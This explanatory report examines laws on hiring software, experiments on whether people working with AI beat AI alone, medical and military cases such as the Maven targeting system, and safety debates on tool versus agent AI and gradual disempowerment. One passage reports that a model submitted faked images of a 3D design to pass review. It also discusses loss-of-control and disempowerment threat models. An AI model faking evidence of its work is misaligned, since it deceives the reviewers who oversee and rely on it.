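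In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission also takes the position that human involvement alone does not remove a system from the high-risk class. Even if the recruiter read all 400 applications, the scoring tool would still be high-risk. The Act requires human oversight, so an employer can't use it as a reason to avoid the Act's other duties.

The draft guidelines are advice about the Act, not part of it, and only the courts can settle what Article 6(3) means. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when the duties for listed systems would start to apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027.

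The different rules give the following results for the same scoring tool.

| | Recruiter reads only the top 40 | Recruiter reads all 400 beside their scores |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Audit, published results and notice | No duties if the score has no more weight than another criterion and never overrules the recruiter |
| California, privacy rules | Notice and other rights for applicants | No duties if the recruiter meets the three conditions |
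| California, civil rights rules | Applies | Applies |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

### The case for drawing a line

Almost all office software helps people make decisions. If a law covered every tool that does so, an employer might need an audit before sorting applicants by years of experience in a spreadsheet. New York's council exempted spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters by name, as Gibson Dunn (2023) notes, and California's privacy regulations exclude spreadsheets as long as they don't replace a human decision. But a list of exempt products can't cover everything, and a spreadsheet formula can rank applicants just as specialist software does.

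New York City has another way to keep spreadsheets out of its law, which covers only techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or how much each one counts. A formula that a manager writes by hand is therefore outside the law, even if it settles the outcome. The city could keep that limit and still cover every machine-learning score that influences a hiring decision. The need to exclude spreadsheets justifies defining the technology carefully, but it is a weak reason to exempt a score because a person also looked at the application.

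The stronger argument for limiting these laws to software that replaces human judgement is that the limit can reward employers for involving people properly. Under California's privacy rules, an employer that trains its recruiters, gives them the whole application and lets them depart from the software's ranking has fewer duties than one that rejects applicants without anyone reading their applications. If both had the same duties, the careful employer would gain less from its extra work. The argument depends on reviewers catching the software's mistakes and regulators checking that the reviews took place. Otherwise, employers have a reason to buy the cheapest review that qualifies.

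The Chamber of Commerce added that some employers receive more applications than they can read, and that many let hiring managers decide how far to rely on a score. Strict rules on software could push employers back towards quick human judgements, which may be just as biased and which nobody audits. *Null Compliance* notes that no law requires employers to disclose the bias of human reviewers, so an applicant who opts out of the software can't tell whether the alternative is fairer. This is a serious objection to banning hiring software, but a weaker one to requiring an audit, which costs money and lets the employer keep using the tool.

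A rule that depends on how much humans are involved is also hard to enforce. An inspector can tell from contracts and invoices whether an employer uses scoring software. To find out how much a score influenced a recruiter, the inspector has to reconstruct how that person weighed each application, which the recruiter may not know. The EU avoids this problem for hiring tools by regulating them whatever the recruiter does, but an employer whose staff read every application carefully must then still meet the duties on high-risk systems.

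## Do people working with AI do better than AI alone?

California's privacy rules and the FDA's fourth test both rely on a person to catch the software's errors. The claim that AI will augment workers depends on a similar assumption, that a person and a machine together will do better than either one alone. Researchers can test this, but many of their experiments compare the pair with only the person or only the machine.

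### Two comparisons

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of the evidence, distinguishes two results. "Human augmentation" means that people with AI do better than people without it. "Human-AI synergy" means that the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. An employer that wants the best result, and is free to choose, has a reason to keep a person on the task only if there is synergy.

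In one example, researchers used the same screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI improved people's accuracy on both tasks. A company selling the review checker could truthfully advertise a gain of 14 percentage points, but its customers would get even better accuracy by using the AI alone. On the bird task, the AI alone was 17 points less accurate than people working with it. A study that reported only people's accuracy with and without AI would not reveal this difference.

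Some arithmetic shows why the result depends so much on how good the AI is. Suppose the AI answers first and a person reviews each answer. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

team accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

A person reviewing an AI's answers improves on the AI alone only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The ratio c/s must exceed 2.7 when the AI is 73 per cent accurate, 9 at 90 per cent, and 99 at 99 per cent. If an AI gets 990 of 1,000 cases right, a reviewer who corrects five of its ten errors loses the whole gain by wrongly changing five right answers.

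The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital might accept a few extra minor mistakes from a reviewer who catches the fatal ones. The formula also leaves out arrangements in which the person and the AI do different parts of the work.

### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To pool tasks as different as reading scans and writing text, they divided each difference in performance by the spread of scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 on this scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

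When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, combinations did better by 0.19, although with only 34 results that gain could be due to chance. Combinations gained 0.46 where the person alone outperformed the AI, and lost 0.54 where the AI outperformed the person. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

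These averages describe AI systems that are now old, and they combine widely varying results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. In more than 95 per cent of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Better ways of dividing the work might have produced better results.

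The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the numbers, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short by 0.35 of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 results because the other experiments didn't measure the AI by itself, so more than nine in ten results don't show whether the person was needed.

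Removing the outliers shrinks the loss to 0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that are a year or more out of date when published. Newer models are stronger, which the arithmetic above suggests makes it harder for a reviewer to improve on their work.

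There are some signs that people and AI get better results when they divide the work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies in the 2024 review and tentatively finds better results where participants learned afterwards whether they had been right. The AI's explanations were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. This raises a difficulty for the FDA's approach, since a doctor who reads the reasons for a recommendation may not learn for months, or ever, whether it was correct.

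Researchers also use the word "synergy" loosely. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with AI than when they worked alone, which is not a comparison with AI alone. People who could converse with the AI gained even on questions it couldn't answer by itself. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the cases it got wrong.

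### The customer-support study

The best-known workplace evidence for augmentation comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of a software company that gave its support agents an AI assistant. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with agents who did not yet have it. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) gives the number of agents as 5,179.

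*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14 per cent more issues per hour. The least experienced and least skilled gained about 34 per cent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Agents who had the assistant and two months in the job did as well as agents who had no assistant and more than six months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant, which was trained on past chats, spread the best agents' habits to everyone else.

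This is strong evidence that AI can help novices, because it comes from thousands of people doing their normal jobs. Whether AI helps experts is less clear. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, suggests that such tools can disrupt how top agents work. Neither finding shows whether an employer needs the agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't. They did not test the assistant answering customers alone, which the language models of the time could not have done well.

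### Automation bias

Seeing the AI's answer changes what the reviewer looks for, but the formula for the team's accuracy assumes that the reviewer's judgement stays the same. People who see a plausible suggestion tend to search for less information and may interpret the evidence to fit it. They stop working out their own answer, and without one they can't notice that the AI's is wrong.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how AI ratings affect radiologists' accuracy. They asked 27 radiologists in Germany to rate mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves, and 12 of the 40 in the main part of the test were wrong. When the rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced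 ones got 20 per cent right, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the very experienced 46 per cent.

Experts resisted bad advice better than novices, but a wrong suggestion still reduced their accuracy by almost half. The experiment included more wrong suggestions than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, so the results are a poor guide to how many patients would be harmed, but they are a good test of whether a trained person looking at the image will catch the mistake. Novices gain the most from a good assistant, but they are also the least able to tell when an assistant is bad.

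Some people make the opposite mistake of distrusting machines and ignoring good advice, which also makes the team do worse than the AI alone. Being more sceptical in general doesn't help, because reviewers have to be sceptical in the right cases.

### Doctors

Medicine has some of the clearest comparisons, because researchers can score a diagnosis. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists eight studies that compared doctors with AI. The AI alone outscored the doctors alone in all eight, but only three also tested doctors using the AI.

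| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six written cases, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Choosing treatment and next steps, five written cases, 92 doctors | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases, 20 doctors | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In every row, doctors did better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. In the second row, doctors using the AI nearly tied with it, so doctors may add more when deciding what to do than when diagnosing the disease. In the first trial, the researchers wrote the prompt for the AI's solo attempts, so part of its 16-point lead over the doctors who used it may reflect better prompting, which doctors could learn. All three trials used models that are now several generations old.

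Studies since then have mostly not tested people working with AI. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a study in Science that included real emergency cases (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). With the information available when a patient first arrived, OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67 per cent of 76 cases, compared with 55 per cent for doctors. The model was given only text, not scans.

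Microsoft's study, also in Science, followed in October. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the system solved 83 per cent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could consult reference material. On more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had reported that the system was more than four times as accurate as physicians on the journal's cases. With reference material allowed, it is 2.3 times as accurate, which is still a very large gap.

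The physicians were generalists. Hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or to a team, and the study included neither, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The cases were also simulations, in which no patient forgets a symptom or refuses a test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulations did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft is planning a hospital study.

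Benchmarks also leave out liability, which falls on a doctor or hospital when a diagnosis is wrong. Patients may want an accountable person in charge even if that person makes the diagnosis slightly less accurate. This is a good argument for keeping doctors, but it is separate from the claim that they catch the machine's errors.

*Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025) reports that Microsoft described the earlier version of the system as a complement to doctors. That may turn out to be right, but the study is not evidence for it, because it compared doctors with the AI and nobody in it used MAI-DxO to treat a patient.

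### Chess after 2005

The amateurs who won the 2005 chess tournament with three computers were an example of synergy, and teams of people and computers kept an advantage over computers alone for some years. At a tournament in 2014, according to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, such teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had praised these teams, had already asked in 2013 whether their advantage was about to end.

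Chess programs then improved greatly. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, over 100 games without losing one. A person who overrules a modern program usually picks a worse move. The closest remaining test of whether people add anything is correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and take days over a move. They still choose which lines the computer explores, but nearly every top-level game is a draw.

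The history of chess gives some support to both sides. People could still improve a computer's play for at least 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so a machine that beats the expert doesn't immediately make the expert useless. But the advantage was temporary, and it shrank, as expected from the arithmetic, because computers left fewer errors to correct. Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, which most jobs lack.

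### Whole projects

Most of these experiments cover tasks that take minutes. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do entire freelance jobs, such as a floor plan, an animated video or a data analysis. They collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, with a median time of 11.5 hours and a median cost of $200. An agent worked alone from the same brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

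In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a pass rate of 41.3 per cent for the new model, about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. In chess, people working with AI kept an advantage over AI alone for many years, but any such advantage could disappear much faster in work like this.

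Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the index jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. The professionals who had done the projects supplied the briefs, so the instructions were complete, whereas real clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft. The index also doesn't test freelancers who use AI, so it can't show whether they would beat the agent on the projects the agent passed.

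Open-ended work remains harder for AI. The research group Epoch AI tested several models on its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two averaged 65 per cent of the marks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

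People still clearly add something by judging AI's work. When the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, tried replacing human judges with AI in 2026, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's success nearly threefold, 新智元 reports. In one 3D modelling project, the model had submitted faked images of its design, which a judge could discover only by opening the file and inspecting the shape. The human judges in the original study spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project and had a professional's finished version for comparison, but few reviewers at work have that much time or a finished version to compare against.

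## How did the idea affect the debate about AI safety?

Many people who worry about AI safety, like hospitals and employers that use AI, rely on a person to catch its mistakes. Safety researchers try to prevent AI from causing serious harm, including harm from loss of control, where AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. A machine that only helps people sounds less likely to escape their control than one that replaces them. Companies and researchers have therefore used the idea of augmentation to reassure the public about where AI is heading, to justify risky uses on the grounds that a person makes the final decision, and to argue for building tools rather than AI agents.

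### Reassurance

In its 2017 principles, IBM promised that its AI would augment people and forecast that AI would not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency. It added that the processes and products containing its AI "will and should remain within human control". IBM said its position rested on science as well as principle, but it named no scientific finding.

Whether AI becomes conscious matters little for control, since a faulty trading program can lose a company a fortune without being conscious. Independent agency is closer to what safety researchers fear, but IBM didn't define the term. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little direction, though a person usually sets the task, so IBM could still defend its forecast that AI wouldn't gain independent agency. Because the forecast fits almost any outcome, it offers little reassurance.

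Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more candid on the same panel at Davos. He wanted AI to help people, not replace them, but called this "a design choice", according to IT World Canada's *IBM CEO assures us that AI won’t attain consciousness*. This implies that companies could also choose to design AI that replaces people.

Industry leaders have since become much less reassuring about AI. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei, whose company makes the Claude models, as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought advanced AI might eventually take over some decisions from humans. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, says Amodei responded by calling it absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will".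 The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had also warned against such a handover.

Castro distinguishes between letting machines govern people and letting them do more of people's work and decision-making. A company can reject the first while doing the second. The Straits Times reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September.

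### A person makes the final decision

The most serious recent dispute over human control concerns the Maven Smart System, which the US data company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps officers plan strikes. Anthropic's Claude is one of the models it has used.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly. US officials have told reporters that American forces hit the school, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

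Palantir and Anthropic both stressed that a human makes the final decision. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain and Europe, told the BBC, in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline, that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision" and called Maven a "support tool". When the BBC asked whether commanders short of time might simply approve what Maven suggested, Mosley said that was a question for the military. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that in June Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played, but that the use broke no Anthropic policy because a human makes the final decision. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons. Its distinction was the same as the one in laws that treat software differently when a person decides.

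Reporters have published two accounts of what went wrong in the deadly school strike in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and other sources who blamed people in March. They thought the compound had probably come from a list of targets that analysts had compiled over decades. The analysts had missed a new wall and a separate entrance in satellite images, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

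In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review gave Bloomberg a different emphasis. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises their account:

- US databases still listed the site as a military facility, although builders appear to have finished separating the school from the base by 2017.
- An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
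- Staff fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.
- Some users expected Maven to flag out-of-date records, though it is unclear why they thought it would.

Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The two accounts are mostly compatible, because people can put bad data into a system and then trust the system to flag it. Users who waited for a warning from Maven were showing automation bias. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on what happened at Minab because they had worked on the review, while many of Albergotti's were describing how the military normally chooses targets. But both sets of sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

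The officials also said that the teams responsible for preventing civilian deaths had shrunk by about 90 per cent across the Defense Department, and that the one at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Spending half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken the remaining person 500 hours, or about six weeks of twelve-hour days. Military lawyers and other reviewers also check targets, but Maven had sped up the selection of targets while the Pentagon cut the number of people checking them.

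David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a human made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, the safeguard that Palantir and Anthropic cited was in place and the strike went ahead anyway. This doesn't prove that human review is useless, because reviewers may have removed other schools from the list, and nobody outside the military can count those. Several facts about Minab also remain unknown:

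- whether Claude processed any material about the school
- whether anyone asked for an automated comparison of old and new satellite images
- how long the person who approved the strike spent on this target
- what Maven showed that person

Some of these questions may never have answers. In March a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether the military had used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

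The military made similar mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody checks, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Shabibi (2026) analysed early use of military AI in Somalia in *Maven's dawn* and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

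Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag problems that human reviewers may have missed. These features may well save lives, but they also mean that the software is now checking the work of the people who are supposed to oversee it.

### Tools instead of agents

Some safety thinkers hoped to avoid the problem by building AI that never acts. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared powerful AI would pursue goals of its own. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Karnofsky agreed that an AI agent with general intelligence would be dangerous but thought nobody needed to build one. Google Maps, for example, shows the driver a route but does not drive the car, and a general AI could give advice on medicine or economics in the same way.

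Karnofsky also gave the example of IBM's Watson, which answered for itself on Jeopardy! but could equally have displayed its best guesses with a score for each and left a person to choose. He expected general AI would ordinarily be built as a "tool" of this kind. This applies the augmentation narrative to safety, since the machine advises a person, who then acts, and it has no aims that could escape human control.

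Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that tool AI would be hard to build and that it was not obvious developers should or would take that approach. Ben West's *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) summarises the exchange. One difficulty is that a tool may propose a plan too complicated for anyone to evaluate. People can use Google Maps safely because they can tell when a route leads into a lake, but with such a plan the user has to trust it or ignore it, so leaving the final decision to a person offers little protection.

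The pseudonymous writer Gwern made an economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent works faster than a tool because it doesn't have to wait for a person to read its advice and carry it out. It can also learn more, because it can try things, see what happens and decide what to look at next. Gwern therefore expected tools to be less capable and less valuable than agents. If that is right, a company that sells only tools will lose customers to one that sells agents, even if both would prefer a world with only tools.

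Karnofsky's forecast was accurate at first. The first widely used chatbots answered questions and left users to act on the replies. Companies then gave similar models access to browsers, files and programming tools, and let them work through many steps alone. GitHub Copilot's move from suggesting lines of code to writing whole changes followed the course Gwern had predicted.

The best-known measure of this change comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks.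 It estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year.

METR's tasks are largely software problems, and 27 hours is the task length at which models fail half the time. The tasks also have checkable answers, which makes it easier for an employer to discard the failures. But the results leave little doubt that agents can do long tasks without a person at each step, and customers are paying for these agents.

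This shows that Gwern was right about what companies would build, but not that Karnofsky was wrong about what would be safer. Since developers can run the same model as a tool or as an agent, a government could still require the tool version for certain uses, as Nadella's phrase "design choice" implies. Military software is moving away from the tool version. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Palantir can automate parts of its platform so that the system links sensor to weapon and a person does almost nothing except approve the target.

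### Why replacing workers may itself be a safety problem

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling. They say governments and markets mostly serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human labour and thought. That dependence gives those in power a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

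If AI does the work more cheaply, the second reason disappears and the first grows weaker. Strikers have no leverage over a company that doesn't need them. People with less income have less influence over what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' work has less to lose by ignoring them. Companies that grow rich from AI can also use the money to change laws and public opinion in their favour. Employers who want to keep people in charge may still hand decisions to AI, because competitors that do so move faster.

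Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. They note that wages account for about 60 per cent of US output. In the relative version, if the economy grew tenfold while that share fell to 6 per cent, total pay would stay the same. Workers could still buy what they used to, but businesses would earn most of their money elsewhere and have much less reason to cater to them. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses also outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities.

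The argument makes the augmentation narrative relevant to AI safety, which IBM didn't intend. If AI complements workers, societies will keep needing them, which would prevent this kind of disaster. If AI replaces them, humanity could lose its influence even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making individual systems obedient is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

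Later researchers have adopted the scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that runs from widespread use of AI through job losses to people who can't meet their basic needs. The flowchart shows that the idea has spread, but it is not independent evidence for the scenario, because it follows an earlier account of gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

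The weakest step in the argument is the claim that governments look after people mainly because they need their labour. Oil states are a rough comparison, since they can also raise money without taxing many workers. Some are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Established political rights can apparently survive when a government has other income. But Norway still needs its people to work, so the comparison can't show what would happen if it didn't.

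Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, draw on this argument to criticise their own field for concentrating on misuse, deceptive models and extinction. They argue that "the greatest immediate risk" may be damage to people's agency and dignity at work, and observe that companies have moved quickly from AI that assists to AI that automates. They recommend support for displaced workers, payment for people whose writing and art train the models, and a wider range of people involved in making policy, to guard against regulatory capture.

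This position paper argues that safety researchers should change their priorities, but it doesn't measure what they work on now. Its case for counting job loss as a risk is persuasive. It is less clear that safety researchers should be the ones to deal with it. Someone who knows how to test a model for deception has no special skill in designing unemployment insurance, and moving that person to labour policy would leave fewer people doing the testing.

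### The argument that institutions will set the pace

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that putting a technology to use takes much longer than inventing it. Electricity did little for factories until their owners had redesigned them around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that a growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI. On this view, supervising AI would help keep people employed as well as help keep AI safe.

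In November 2026, they restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they maintain that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does easily verified work and how well it does open-ended work, and want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

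Narayanan and colleagues disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether an organisation that keeps people in control can survive competition with one that doesn't. Maven offers some evidence for each side. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 but didn't make it a permanent programme until 2026, which is slow. But CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports Palantir's claim that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and estimates that there are about 80,000. The Pentagon also cut most of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Institutions may well set the pace, as Narayanan and colleagues expect, but they can also decide to go faster and fund less supervision.

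### Which worry gets the attention

People on each side have accused the other of creating a distraction. Critics of the technology companies have often complained that talk of extinction may have drawn attention away from job losses, and there is some evidence about this. There is almost no evidence about the opposite claim, that talk of helpful AI may have made loss of control seem far-fetched.

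Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to extract the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show that features many AI researchers and executives. They found 209 conclusions about extinction and 120 about jobs. Guests were more hopeful about jobs, with 66 optimistic conclusions and 36 pessimistic ones, compared with 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction. The study only counted topics on one podcast, so it can't show whether guests would have said more about jobs if they had said less about extinction.

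Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes ordinary readers worry less about another. The result may not hold for lawmakers, editors and research funders, who have to choose how to use limited time and money.

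No study appears to have measured whether hearing that AI will augment workers makes people less concerned about losing control of AI. Promises of augmentation and warnings about AI risk have coexisted, even within one company. Two months after Microsoft introduced its office Copilot, the company's chief technology officer signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

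If fear of AI catastrophe has pushed aside concern about jobs, this is most likely to have happened in government policy. The White House accord with six AI companies fits that explanation, since it has no reported terms on jobs. But the first Trump administration also did little for displaced workers beyond training, at a time when hardly anyone in government was talking about extinction.

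## What has happened to jobs so far?

Mass unemployment has not arrived. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. People count as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so the rate can fall when people stop looking. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

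The monthly change in jobs has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so a loss of 6,000 in a single month is much the same as no change. National totals can also hide losses in particular occupations, so economists check whether people in occupations exposed to AI have done worse than others.

### Two studies that found little change

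The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked for disruption across the whole US economy. Its researchers measured how far the mix of occupations had moved since November 2022, using a dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₀|

Here sᵢ is the share of workers now in occupation i, and sᵢ₀ is the share at the start. D is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. If a town starts with 40 clerks and 60 carers and ends with 35 clerks and 65 carers, D is 5 per cent.

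Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix of occupations changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that the speed-up began before the release. The proportions of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely moved, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise.

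The index measures change from every cause, so it doesn't estimate AI's own effect. The researchers say they might miss a small disruption but would notice a severe one.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on which workers used AI. Working with Denmark's statistics office, they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including accountants, customer support specialists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024.

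Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups changed. Suppose chatbot users' average pay rose from 100 to 106 after ChatGPT appeared, and non-users' pay rose from 96 to 102. Both groups gained 6, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. The method assumes that both groups' pay would have changed by the same amount if chatbots had never existed.

The measured differences in pay and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or lose staff, including early-career staff, at a different rate from other workplaces.

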